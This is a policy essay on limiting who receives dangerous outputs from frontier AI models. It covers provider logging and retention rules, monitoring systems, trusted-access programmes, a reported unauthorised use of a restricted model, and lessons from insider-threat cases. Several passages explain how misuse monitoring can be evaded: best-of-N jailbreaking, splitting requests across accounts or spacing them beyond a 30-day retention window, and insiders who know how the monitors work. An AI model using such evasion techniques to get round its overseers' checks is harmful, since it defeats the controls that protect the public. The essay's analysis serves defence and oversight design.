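For example, suppose a penetration tester with vetted access could sell an exploit for £20,000. He thinks there is a 40% chance that somebody will discover the sale, and he values the career and money he would lose at £100,000. Without a log, investigators would have a 10% chance of tracing the exploit to him, so his expected penalty is 0.4 × 0.1 × £100,000, or £4,000, which is less than he would make from the sale. If a log raises the chance of attribution to 75%, his expected penalty rises to £30,000 and he is better off not selling.

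The log helps less if a user can act under someone else's name. OpenAI has tried to make it harder to do this with a stolen password. According to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), individuals who use its most permissive cyber models have had to turn on phishing-resistant account security since 1 June, while organisations may instead attest that their own login system has it. An account's owner can now less plausibly blame misuse on a stolen password, but can still lend the account to someone else.

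Because p_d and p_a are probabilities, their product cannot exceed 1, so even a perfect log will not deter someone for whom G is larger than F. This applies to someone who expects to die in the attack he is planning, or who would accept prison for his cause.

The penalty can also be small because nobody can impose a larger one. A state will protect a scientist in its weapons programme from foreign courts, so the worst the provider can do is close his account. That is a small loss if he already has the protocol he wanted. Account closure was also a small penalty for the operators who replaced their banned Claude accounts with new ones.

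The inequality also omits the harm to victims, because it includes only what the offender gains and loses. For theft, a court can set the penalty near the harm, but no offender has enough to lose to match the harm of a pandemic, and punishment would not reverse the deaths.

Accountability logs deter almost no harm from mistake or influence, because the readers in those cases are not planning any misuse. The logs can still help these readers. For example, a hospital that discovers a tenfold overdose in a treatment plan can use its logs to find every nurse who received the plan and warn them before the next injection.

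### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Many companies that use AI for sensitive work have negotiated zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no record of their prompts and outputs. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a rule under which the company would keep prompts and outputs from Mythos-class models, which include Fable, for 30 days on every platform that offered them. Consumer users noticed no change because Anthropic already kept their data. The rule affected organisations with zero-retention agreements, including those that used Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned the research firm's clients that the requirement overrode agreements they had already negotiated and that they could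 not opt out.

Anthropic argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One of its examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. If each variation has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is about 92%. A filter that checks each request in isolation cannot detect this pattern, but anyone with the full record can see that one person tried 500 variations of the same request.

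The full record also helps against the split requests that worried Wybitul. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites an operation that Anthropic documented in September. It targeted about 50 organisations, and in it one AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

Customers objected, especially in regulated industries. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that when another firm will hold their data, companies have to notify their own customers and amend contracts. Many also work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports. The customers generally accepted the reasons for monitoring, but wanted their own staff to do any human review of flagged conversations.

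Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that its logging requirement would be unpopular and could harm its business, particularly if competitors did not do the same. In the report, the company still called the requirement essential for stopping attacks that span many requests.

OpenAI did not follow, and its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) promised to keep the arrangement for eligible customers. It also previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across a customer's interactions while the text stays on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. If the software finds a problem, OpenAI learns its category and severity but does not see the conversation.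 The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had given few details about the system, including how it would handle false alarms. OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish a technical paper in September.

Despite their dispute, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that providers need to look across conversations. An OpenAI executive gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. OpenAI had a commercial reason to deny this need, so its agreement is fairly good evidence for that part of Anthropic's case, but not for the further claim that the provider has to hold the text itself.

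Anthropic also did not show that 30 days was the right period. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the company argued only for storing data for a "meaningful period of time".

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores the records in its own cloud account, Anthropic's software scans them, and the customer's staff do any human review. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with zero data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this exception to customers' internal business applications, though it can also cover the business customers of some products built on Claude. The exception applies to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 but not the Mythos models, and Anthropic may withdraw it,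 for instance after misuse.

An early version of the system opened as a public beta on 23 November. In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Bloomberg reporter Metz explains that customers must still keep their data for 30 days, but on their own cloud services and under their own encryption keys. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which makes occasional 15-minute scans. When the software finds a potential problem, the customer gets an alert with details of the related transcripts. Anthropic also gets an alert, but no access to the data.

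| | Anthropic's June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer | The customer, or OpenAI without the keys |
| What the AI company can see after an alert | The flagged conversation | The alert and related metadata | The category and severity |
| Who investigates the text | Anthropic's approved reviewers | The customer | The customer, which may share it with OpenAI |

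The rollout was still partial in late November. Eligible organisations could use the beta through Anthropic, Amazon and Google's platforms, but Microsoft support was still to come. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the protection on Anthropic's platform applied to requests through the main programming interface. It did not automatically extend to uploaded files, batch results or sessions of Anthropic's managed agents. The temporary permission to use Fable with zero retention remained in place, so some customers were presumably still using it without either form of 30-day record.

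Accounts of the beta differ on what a customer's staff can read. Exame reports that the safety records can contain prompts, responses and the model's reasoning, in a protected format that the customer's team cannot read directly. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, writes that the security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Both accounts could be true if the team uses the transcript numbers in the alert to find the conversations in the company's ordinary application logs. A company without such logs would have little to examine.

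Moving the records to customers could make some misuse harder to detect. Anthropic originally argued that it had to compare activity across accounts as well as over time. If an attacker steals credentials from five companies and sends a fifth of his requests through each, each company's records contain only a fifth of the pattern. Anthropic would have to connect the fragments using alerts and metadata, and there may be no alerts if each fragment looks innocent. The arrangement also works only if customers reliably review their own activity.

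The rule also has a gap in the models it covers. Anthropic's list of covered models in late November contained three versions of Mythos and three of Fable, but not Opus 5.5, which rivals Mythos 5.1 at cybersecurity. Organisations with a zero-retention agreement could therefore keep using Opus 5.5 under that agreement. The model's ordinary safeguards still applied, but checks on single requests tend to miss attacks made of harmless-looking pieces.

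### OpenAI's limits for permissive cyber models

Four months before its promise of zero data retention, OpenAI warned that access to permissive models "may come with limitations", especially on zero data retention. The warning appeared in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), which introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber in April. OpenAI was most concerned about customers who reach its models through other companies' platforms, where it may know less about the user, the environment and the purpose of a request.

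Requiring records is sensible here because GPT-5.4-Cyber refuses less than the standard model, so OpenAI relies more on its judgement of the recipient. If that judgement is wrong, a log may be the main way to find out. Anthropic normally requires people in its Cyber Verification Program to accept data retention for the same reason. But OpenAI's wording lets it decide case by case, and a security company could not tell from the announcement whether it would have to give up zero retention to use the model.

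### The privacy cost of keeping records

A bank's prompts might describe a merger that nobody outside the deal knows about. With zero data retention, the provider has no stored copy for a thief to steal or a court to demand. Under the June rule, a copy exists for at least 30 days, and the bank has to trust the company holding it.

By default, no Anthropic staff can read retained conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for example when an automated system flags possible harm. Anthropic records each access in a log that it calls "tamper-proof" and says reviewers cannot suppress or change. Eligible organisations can add their own encryption keys and receive audit logs of access to their data. Forrester says Anthropic has also ruled out using the data to train models or for any purpose other than safety.

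The access log makes the reviewers themselves accountable, so its value depends on who can check it. A log that only Anthropic can inspect protects customers from a rogue reviewer if his colleagues act on what they find. If Anthropic gave each customer the root of a Merkle tree of the log every day, customers could also detect later changes the company made to the log.

Forrester suggests that safety monitoring and government visibility have moved closer together. It notes that the 30-day retention period matches one in a White House executive order, which set up a voluntary framework for sharing new models with the government before release. The match is weak evidence, since the order concerns models and the retention rule concerns customers' conversations. The simpler concern is that retaining conversations creates records a government can demand, and Anthropic says it will keep data for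 longer than 30 days when the law requires it.

A monitoring system that examined a million honest conversations and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would produce 1,000 false alerts. Under the June rule, flagged conversations are the ones that Anthropic's reviewers may read and that the company may keep after 30 days, so honest users whose work looks suspicious are among those who lose the most privacy. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, no outsider reads their conversations, but Help Net Security points out that the customer then has to provide staff to review the alerts.

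Customer-held storage therefore prevents much of the loss of privacy for a company that already keeps its own records securely. It is less attractive to a company that wanted no record at all, since the text now exists for 30 days in an account the company has to pay for and defend.

### Misuse that surfaces nine months later

Suppose someone obtains a protocol for growing a dangerous virus from an AI model on 10 June, spends months in a laboratory, and causes an outbreak the following March. If no system flagged the conversation and no law required anyone to keep it, a provider that deletes conversations within 30 days could have erased it by 10 July, eight months before investigators had any reason to look.

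Let w be the probability that the harm comes to light within the retention period, and let f be the probability that, if it doesn't, an automated system flags the conversation before deletion. The probability that the text survives for investigators is w + (1 − w)f. For a stolen password that a thief uses the next day, w might be close to 1, but for a biological weapon it is close to 0, so the probability is roughly f. Attribution then depends almost entirely on automated flagging, because if an attacker evades it, the text will probably be deleted before anyone investigates.

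This also weakens deterrence. If the penetration tester's buyer will not use the exploit for nine months, and monitoring has a 20% chance of flagging the relevant conversation, the chance of attribution falls from 75% to 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 10%, or 23%. The expected penalty is then £9,200, so selling the exploit for £20,000 is again worth the risk.

An attacker can also exploit the 30-day window by working slowly. Ten requests sent 31 days apart take 279 days, and no two fall within the same window. A provider could respond by deleting the text but keeping a small summary of each account's suspicious activity. An analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) said that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. He also cautioned that OpenAI's system detects misuse without creating a forensic record, and that zero data retention leaves customers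 to collect the evidence themselves.

Keeping everything for nine months would solve the problem in the example, but a thief who broke into the store would find about nine times as much text. To reduce that exposure, the provider could delete the text after 30 days and keep only its hash, the account and the time for several years. If the police found a copy of the protocol in March, the provider could hash it and look for a match. The provider would need to add a random number to each text before hashing it, so that someone who stole the hashes couldn't test guesses about short messages. It would store those numbers separately and use them to run searches for the police.

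The match works only if the police have the exact text. Changing a single comma changes the hash, and an attacker who copies the protocol into a notebook in his own words leaves nothing to compare. This is one reason to consider marking copies so that a leak can be traced. The other records would show which accounts were active and when, but thousands of honest virologists might have used the model in the same week.

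## Trusted institutions and the people inside them

When a hospital applies for access to a dosing program, the provider assesses the hospital, but the people who read the answers will be its pharmacists, its temporary staff and perhaps technicians from the company that maintains its computers. Providers let the hospital choose these readers because they cannot assess every employee of every customer, while an employer already knows who works in its pharmacy. The drawback is that the provider no longer decides who reads the answers.

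### The chain of delegation

The provider gives access to an organisation, which then gives it to its staff and contractors. Each step relies on an assumption, and the provider itself can rarely check those made after the first step.

| Step | Assumption | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider approves an organisation | The organisation is genuine and will keep to the conditions | The provider, from documents and attestations |
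| The organisation gives its staff access | It chooses people who need the model and removes those who leave | The organisation's administrators |
| The organisation, or the provider itself, brings in a contractor | The contractor screens its employees and secures its systems | The contractor, and its client if the contract allows inspections |
| A member of staff uses the model | The approved person is at the keyboard, doing approved work | Colleagues, managers and whoever reads the logs |

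For example, OpenAI now runs its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity under the name Daybreak. OpenAI approves a company's workspace, and the workspace's owner then decides which employees may use the more permissive settings. OpenAI advises owners to leave those settings off by default and turn them on only for particular roles.

Delegation also means that the list of approved recipients understates how many people can read the outputs. If a provider approves 50 organisations and each gives access to 60 people, 3,000 people can read them. If each person has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing or lending the access in a given year, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%. If each organisation then hires a contractor with 40 more users, the probability rises to about 39%, although the provider's list has not changed. In practice the risks would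 be correlated, because one careless administrator can expose everyone's access at once.

### The Mythos Preview incident

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from the public. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the model had, during testing, found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser and written working exploits. Anthropic gave access for defensive work to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to around 40 other organisations.

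Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and an anonymous person familiar with the matter, as well as screenshots and a live demonstration from the group. The group had reached the model through the environment of an Anthropic contractor, apparently with help from someone employed by a contractor.

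Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment.

The group said it acted out of curiosity. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group said it had used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, not for cyberattacks. Bloomberg's source said the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

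The demonstration is good evidence that these people could use Mythos. The claims about what they had done with it during the previous two weeks, and about their access to other models, come from the group's side, and the demonstration does not support them. It is unclear how many people used Mythos this way or when their access ended. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) said on 23 April that the group reportedly still had access. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

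The access came through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, and none of these reports blames Apple, Google or any other partner. Choosing partners carefully could not have prevented it. A provider that wants to know who can reach a model has to count its own contractors as well as its customers.

If its account is accurate, the group had used the model regularly for two weeks without triggering an alarm that cut off its access. One possible reason is that a request for a simple website looks harmless. A monitor for dangerous content would not flag such a request, even from an unauthorised user, so recipient control needs separate checks on who is using the model.

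David Lindner, a security chief quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The reported leak happened by a different route, but he was right that a leak becomes more likely as more people have access. He also inferred that China must already have breached the model, but his only evidence was how easily a group of hobbyists had got in.

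### Security vendors that serve their own customers

An organisation with ordinary Daybreak approval may not resell its access, build it into products for customers or let outsiders use it. OpenAI makes an exception for members of its Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, launched in June 2026. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* reports that security vendors in the programme could use GPT-5.5, with safeguards relaxed for trusted users, in what they sell. Until then, approved organisations had mostly used OpenAI's cyber models on systems they owned or had permission to test.

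OpenAI expanded the programme on 10 August. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists partners including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. They can apply for Daybreak Blue, for a broad range of defensive work, or Daybreak Red, for more closely governed work such as penetration testing. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reported that some members would also receive GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses fewer high-risk tasks.

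The programme allows two arrangements. In a managed service, the vendor's trained staff operate the model and the customer receives the result. In a product integration, the vendor builds the model into a tool that the customer uses, within what OpenAI calls "bounded product workflows and curated outputs". Neither arrangement gives the customer access to the underlying model.

A managed service adds a step to the chain but can greatly reduce the number of people who can prompt the model. If 1,000 companies each had five approved users, 5,000 people could enter any prompt they liked, compared with 50 if a single vendor served all the companies with 50 analysts. Customers would still read the findings, and a disgruntled employee could exploit a list of unrepaired weaknesses in their company's network. But each list covers only one customer's systems, so it is much less dangerous than a model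 that will attack any system.

A product integration gives less protection of this kind, because the customer's actions determine what the model does. Safety then depends on how tightly the vendor limits the tool, which is a form of content control.

The vendor also decides whether a job is legitimate, which OpenAI used to do. If a criminal poses as a company's IT manager and orders a penetration test, the vendor's analysts could carry out an attack in good faith. OpenAI says that safeguards "can include" identity checks, defined testing scopes, logging, monitoring and human oversight, depending on the work. That wording does not commit every partner to every safeguard, so an outsider cannot tell which ones apply to a particular service.

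Vendors have a commercial reason to approve customers, since refusing one means losing revenue. OpenAI's *Become a Daybreak partner* invites companies to "build, co-sell, and deliver" products with it. Some vendors may still be cautious. The security company Check Point, quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cyber Program with New Tools*, said it would begin with tightly controlled defensive uses and expand as it validated protections against misuse. But Check Point set this policy itself, and a competitor could gain customers by moving faster.

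### Insiders at nuclear sites, banks and armies

Vetted access to AI is too new to have much of a record of insider threats, but other institutions have dealt with them for decades. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects cases from nuclear sites, intelligence agencies, armies and banks. In every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known, an insider took the material or helped. Bunn and Sagan deliberately chose failures, so their cases show how protection fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does. They consider serious insider problems relatively rare.

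Several of the cases involve people who at first gave their employers no reason for suspicion. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear facility for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. He had not yet planned the theft when he was hired, so a background check at that time could not have detected it.

Some insiders are coerced. In 2004, thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where the vault opened only if two managers worked together. According to Bunn and Sagan, the thieves kidnapped the families of two managers to force the managers to help. An attacker who wants an output from a vetted model could coerce an approved scientist in the same way, even if she is honest.

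Colleagues often notice that something is wrong but do nothing. Sharif Mobley, who worked at five US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, told fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. Apparently none of them reported it. He was arrested in Yemen in 2010 over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. Major Nidal Hasan defended suicide bombers to colleagues and superiors for years before he shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood in 2009, yet his written evaluations were all positive. Removing an officer took a lot of work, the Army was short of psychiatrists, and his superiors knew he would soon transfer to another base.

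Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97% of the insiders had worried supervisors or colleagues beforehand. This makes insiders sound easier to find than they are, because the study started with known saboteurs. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, 500 of them worry a colleague each year, and one is a saboteur. Even if the saboteur is almost certain to be among the 500, the company would still have about 500 people to investigate.

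Insiders also work together more often than security managers expect. Conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database. Yet when Bunn and a colleague surveyed nuclear security experts, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

### The anthrax letters of 2001

The best-known case of a suspected insider in biology began in autumn 2001, when someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to US senators and news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main laboratory for infectious diseases, sent the letters alone. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court tested the evidence.

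Investigators had considered more than 1,000 possible suspects. In 2007, they traced the spores genetically to RMR-1029, a flask Ivins had created and maintained, and then focused on the few people who could have accessed it. The result also cleared Steven Hatfill, publicly known as a person of interest since 2002. He once had access to the same strain of anthrax at the same laboratory, but never to the rooms that held the flask.

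The FBI asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academy of Sciences, to review the science. Its committee found that the genetic results were consistent with the flask as the source but did not prove it, and that the link was weaker than the Department of Justice had claimed. Some of the matching mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, and the investigation had not rigorously examined that possibility. In KUNC's *FBI faulted for overstating science in anthrax case* (2011), the committee's vice chair, David Relman, says that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from.

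The committee did not examine the other evidence against Ivins, such as his unusual hours in the laboratory before each mailing, and took no position on his guilt. So the official conclusion could still be right even though the genetic evidence is weaker than the government said.

If the FBI is right about the 2001 anthrax letters, the killer was an expert whom a respected institution had trusted with anthrax for years. Bunn and Sagan doubt that he meant to kill anyone. They think he probably wanted to revive interest in the threat of anthrax and in his own vaccine work. A check for loyalty to a foreign power or a terrorist group would not have found that motive.

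A court-authorised panel led by psychiatrists later reviewed Ivins's medical history and concluded, Lawfare reported, that decades of mental problems should have disqualified him. But the panel knew what he was accused of, and most people with a history of mental illness never harm anyone. His managers may also have known less than the panel. The Christian Science Monitor's *How did anthrax suspect Ivins keep security clearance?* suggests that they may not have known he had sought help, and that relatives and colleagues may have been reluctant to report him.

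The Army looked at Ivins again after the murders the FBI attributes to him. CBS News reports that it granted him a security clearance in September 2004, almost three years after the murders. It withdrew his access to the strain in November 2007, after the FBI had searched his house. It did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009.

### Which remedies work for information

Most measures against insiders come from places that guard physical objects. Some of these measures work less well for AI outputs, because an insider can copy an output without anything going missing from an inventory, and nobody can make a reader forget what they have read.

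| Remedy | Physical materials | AI outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Renewed checks | Can end access before a theft | Can prevent further outputs, but not the use of those already read |
| Two-person rule | Can apply every time someone handles the material | Can apply to the request, but not to later use |
| Least privilege | Useful | More useful, because nobody can recall the information afterwards |
| Reporting duties | Useful if colleagues speak up | The same, but colleagues see fewer signs of theft |
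| Inventories, seals and searches at exits | Can reveal that something is missing | Almost no use against memory |

**Renewed checks.** These are the main answer to people who change after an employer hires them. Let T be the time between checks and c the probability that a check notices the change. If the change is equally likely at any moment and the checks are independent, the average delay before someone notices is

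T/2 + T(1 − c)/c.

If a check every three years catches an offender half the time, offenders go undetected for four and a half years on average. Yearly checks of the same quality reduce that to a year and a half. That may be fast enough to stop someone who steals small amounts of material over a decade, but an approved virologist needs only a few minutes to obtain a protocol. Better checks do not always help, either. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests.

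**Two-person rules.** A hospital might keep morphine in a cupboard that needs two pharmacists' keys. It could apply the same idea to an AI by having a second pharmacist approve any unusual request before the program answers. This would stop a lone insider from getting the output, but once she has read it, she can use it alone. The cupboard needs both keys each time someone takes morphine. The approver should see only the request, because reading the answer too would double the number of people who know it.

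Requiring a second person's approval also helps less than simple multiplication suggests. If one employee in 1,000 would misuse an output, only one in a million randomly chosen pairs would consist of two such employees. But conspirators choose each other, and kidnappers can coerce two people, as they did at the Northern Bank. A hospital could make collusion harder by assigning the approver at random, but an honest approver could still believe a plausible excuse.

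**Least privilege** means giving each person only the access their work requires. It is the remedy best suited to information because it takes effect before anyone learns anything. For example, OpenAI advises enabling the permissive settings only for particular roles, and it requires API requests to GPT-6 Cyber to come from approved network addresses. Narrow access can also protect the innocent, as Hatfill's case illustrates.

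Least privilege does little about a person whose work requires the dangerous material. Ivins made the flask and looked after it, so he would still have had access even if the rule had been strictly applied. For AI outputs, an employer can at least divide a project so that no single person sees every part, but colleagues who need to work together will often explain their parts to each other.

**Reporting duties** can work as well for information as for materials when the warning sign is the person's behaviour, such as Mobley's remarks to his union. They work less well for information when the sign is the theft itself, since a colleague might notice someone carrying a vial to the car park but will not notice someone remembering a page. A formal duty is also not enough, as the plants where Mobley worked had one. Reporting has to be easy, and the person who reports must not suffer for it. If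 staff expect to lose their jobs for seeking psychiatric help, a duty to report illness may lead them to hide it.

Controls designed for materials suit a large model's weights fairly well, because the weights take up many gigabytes and a thief has to copy them to a device or send them over a network. A provider can limit how much data leaves its servers, search for unapproved copies and require two engineers to authorise a transfer. A two-page protocol could get past all of these controls because it is short enough to memorise.

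### The provider's own staff

The provider's own staff are in effect the top access tier, and customer vetting doesn't cover them. Some employees could run a model without its safeguards, add an account to the approved list, or switch off a classifier.

Staff who know how the monitoring works are especially hard to catch. Robert Hanssen, who was convicted of espionage in 2001, worked in the part of the FBI that hunted spies. He searched the FBI's database for his own name to learn whether he was under investigation, and avoided postings that would have required a lie detector test. Bunn and Sagan therefore recommend supervising most closely the people who know most about an organisation's defences. At an AI company, these would include the engineers who maintain the classifiers and the reviewers who investigate alerts.

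Within the provider, two-person rules are more useful than they are for outputs, because many of the dangerous acts are changes to a system. If adding an account to the approved list requires one engineer to propose the change and another to confirm it, a single insider cannot admit an accomplice. The system can enforce this rule for every change. An engineer who only wants to read an output himself doesn't need to change the list, so the provider also has to restrict and log its staff's use of the unsafeguarded model.

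As another precaution, a provider can end an engineer's access before telling him that he has lost his job. In the study of computer sabotage, 92% of the cases followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute. It is harder to know what to do about an engineer who has only missed a promotion, and cutting off everyone with a grievance would create more grievances. Bunn and Sagan say that working complaint procedures and recognition for good work can reduce resentment at little expense.

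Outsiders cannot easily check any of these measures. A customer has to satisfy the provider before it gets access, but usually nobody outside the provider approves the individual employees who run the model.

### The case for relying on institutions

The argument for trusting organisations is that they have more to lose than individuals do. A company that lets its staff misuse a model may lose customers or a professional licence, or be held liable in court. It therefore has reason to supervise its staff, whom it sees every day and can dismiss. If each organisation controls its own people, the provider only has to choose good organisations.

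In April 2026, Anthropic had a strong reputational incentive to control who used Mythos. It was suing the US Department of Defense for blacklisting it as a supply-chain risk, and The Next Web notes that its case rested partly on its claim to control access rigorously. People outside its control reportedly used Mythos anyway. The contractor's employee did not have Anthropic's reputation to protect, and an incentive that is strong for a company's executives can be weak for someone two contracts away.

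Concern for reputation or income can also lead an organisation to hide its problems. The Wackenhut Corporation guarded Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, and its pay depended partly on how its guards performed in mock attacks. In 2004, government inspectors found that managers had been telling the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings would be targeted. The company had received "outstanding" scores and $2.2 million in bonuses. If an AI provider asked partners to report their own security failures and removed those that reported many, partners would have a similar reason to conceal failures. The provider could weaken that incentive by running unannounced tests and treating promptly reported failures more leniently than hidden ones.

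A licence gives an organisation something to lose only if the regulator is willing to revoke it. Bunn and Sagan describe an incident before the September 2001 attacks in which an inspector found a guard asleep for more than half an hour at a US nuclear facility. The incident was not treated as serious because no terrorists were attacking at the time. The threat of closure may be even weaker when the government owns the institution, as it did the Army's laboratory.

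Legal liability can compensate victims and encourage precautions, but it comes after the harm. The family of Robert Stevens, the first person to die from the anthrax letters, sued for $50 million. ProPublica's *Secret reports with security spotty many had access to anthrax* describes internal reports, due for release in that lawsuit, of lax security and wide access to anthrax.

An organisation, like an individual offender, has too little to lose to match the harm of a catastrophe, so it has too little incentive to spend on precautions. Suppose a company has assets of £50 million, and an employee could steal a protocol whose misuse would cause £10 billion of damage. If spending £1 million a year cut the annual probability of such a theft from 1% to zero, society would save an expected £100 million a year, but the company would save only £500,000 and would have a financial reason not to spend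 the money. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap if insurers inspected their clients and charged careless ones more. If the employee instead leaked a customer database and the damage cost £5 million to put right, the company could pay the whole bill, so its own interest would be a much better guide to how carefully it would supervise its staff.

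## Onward sharing by approved recipients

Onward sharing occurs when an approved recipient passes an output, or what they learned from it, to someone who is not approved. The argument that recipient control is enough assumes, as its fourth premise, that what an approved reader learns stays with that reader. Some onward sharing is misconduct, but some is the reason the recipient asked for access. An output can therefore reach people the provider never vetted even if every approved recipient is loyal and careful.

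### Leaks, slips, publications and products

| Kind of sharing | Example | What the sharer wants |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate leak | A penetration tester sells an exploit | The buyer to have the restricted content |
| Careless disclosure | A virologist emails a protocol to the wrong mailing list | Nothing, since she hasn't noticed |
| Legitimate publication | A laboratory describes an AI-designed experiment in a journal | Other scientists to check and repeat the work |
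| Product | A company sells a drug or releases a software fix that it developed from an output | Customers to benefit |

Malicious insiders leak outputs deliberately, and an employer can reduce careless disclosure with training and email filters. But approved recipients also share outputs through publications and products, which a provider can't treat as failures. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as limited to vetted partners in areas like cybersecurity and the life sciences. In both fields, most work helps the public only once it is shared outside the organization. A security team that finds a vulnerability has to tell the software's maker, who then sends a fix to every user. A pharmaceutical company has to describe its drug to regulators and doctors.

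Anthropic itself uses its restricted models in this way. It announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that it would publish results in which a scientific model trained by Mythos 5 outperformed one from a recent paper in *Science*. It also said its protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design by around ten times.

A provider that banned all onward sharing would make access pointless for many of the people it most wants to help, because they need to publish or sell their work. It has to judge how much of the dangerous content remains in what they release. A finished drug reveals one molecule but not the toxic candidates the chemists rejected along the way. A software fix reveals more, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack people who haven't updated. The methods section of a paper may reveal everything, because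 it is meant to let others repeat the experiment.

### Who can pass on a right

Computer scientists have studied onward sharing inside computers since the 1970s. Their basic tool is the access matrix, a table with a row for each account and a column for each file. Each cell lists what the account may do with the file. In a simple example, Asha, an approved virologist, has saved an AI's answer as a file called Protocol and let Ben, an approved colleague, read it. Ben keeps a file of notes that Carl, who has no approval, may read.

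| | Protocol | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Asha | own, read | – |
| Ben | read | own, read, write |
| Carl | – | read |

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) gives precise rules for how such a matrix can change. Each command checks whether certain rights are in the matrix and, if they are, adds or deletes rights, accounts or files. In the paper's simplest example, anyone can create a file and becomes its owner. The owner can give other accounts the right to read, write or execute the file, and can take these rights back. Under those commands, Ben cannot give Carl the right to read Protocol because Ben doesn't own it.

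A system is safe, in their sense, if an unreliable account cannot pass a right to someone who did not already have it. Harrison and colleagues proved that no program can take any set of commands and any starting matrix and determine whether a given right could leak. Because commands can create new accounts and files, the matrix can grow without limit, and a designer can use it as the memory of a computer. The designer can then choose commands so that a right leaks if and only if a chosen calculation finishes. No program can decide for every possible calculation whether it will finish, so no program can decide for every possible system whether a right will leak.

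The question is decidable for some restricted systems. If no command can create accounts or files, the matrix has a fixed size and a finite number of possible states. Three accounts, two files and three kinds of right allow 2¹⁸, or 262,144, different matrices, and a program can check every one that the commands can reach. In the take-grant model, accounts can pass on rights only through a few fixed rules, and a program can answer the question quickly even for large systems.

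Harrison and colleagues also found a method for "mono-operational" systems, in which each command makes only one change. They admitted these systems are not very realistic. Even their own command for creating a file makes two changes, because it adds the file and then records the owner. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found and corrected a mistake in the proof of how hard this restricted problem is.

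The undecidability result rules out a single method that works for every system, but an AI provider may still be able to prove what its own access rules allow. If only the provider's administrators can add accounts to the approved list, a verifier can inspect the commands and confirm that no customer can add one. The result is mainly a reason to keep the rules simple, which becomes harder once customers' own administrators can create accounts and delegate their powers.

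### Rules that follow the information

Even a perfect proof about rights would not keep the protocol from Carl. Ben can read the Protocol file and copy its text into Notes, where Carl can find it without ever acquiring a right to the original file.

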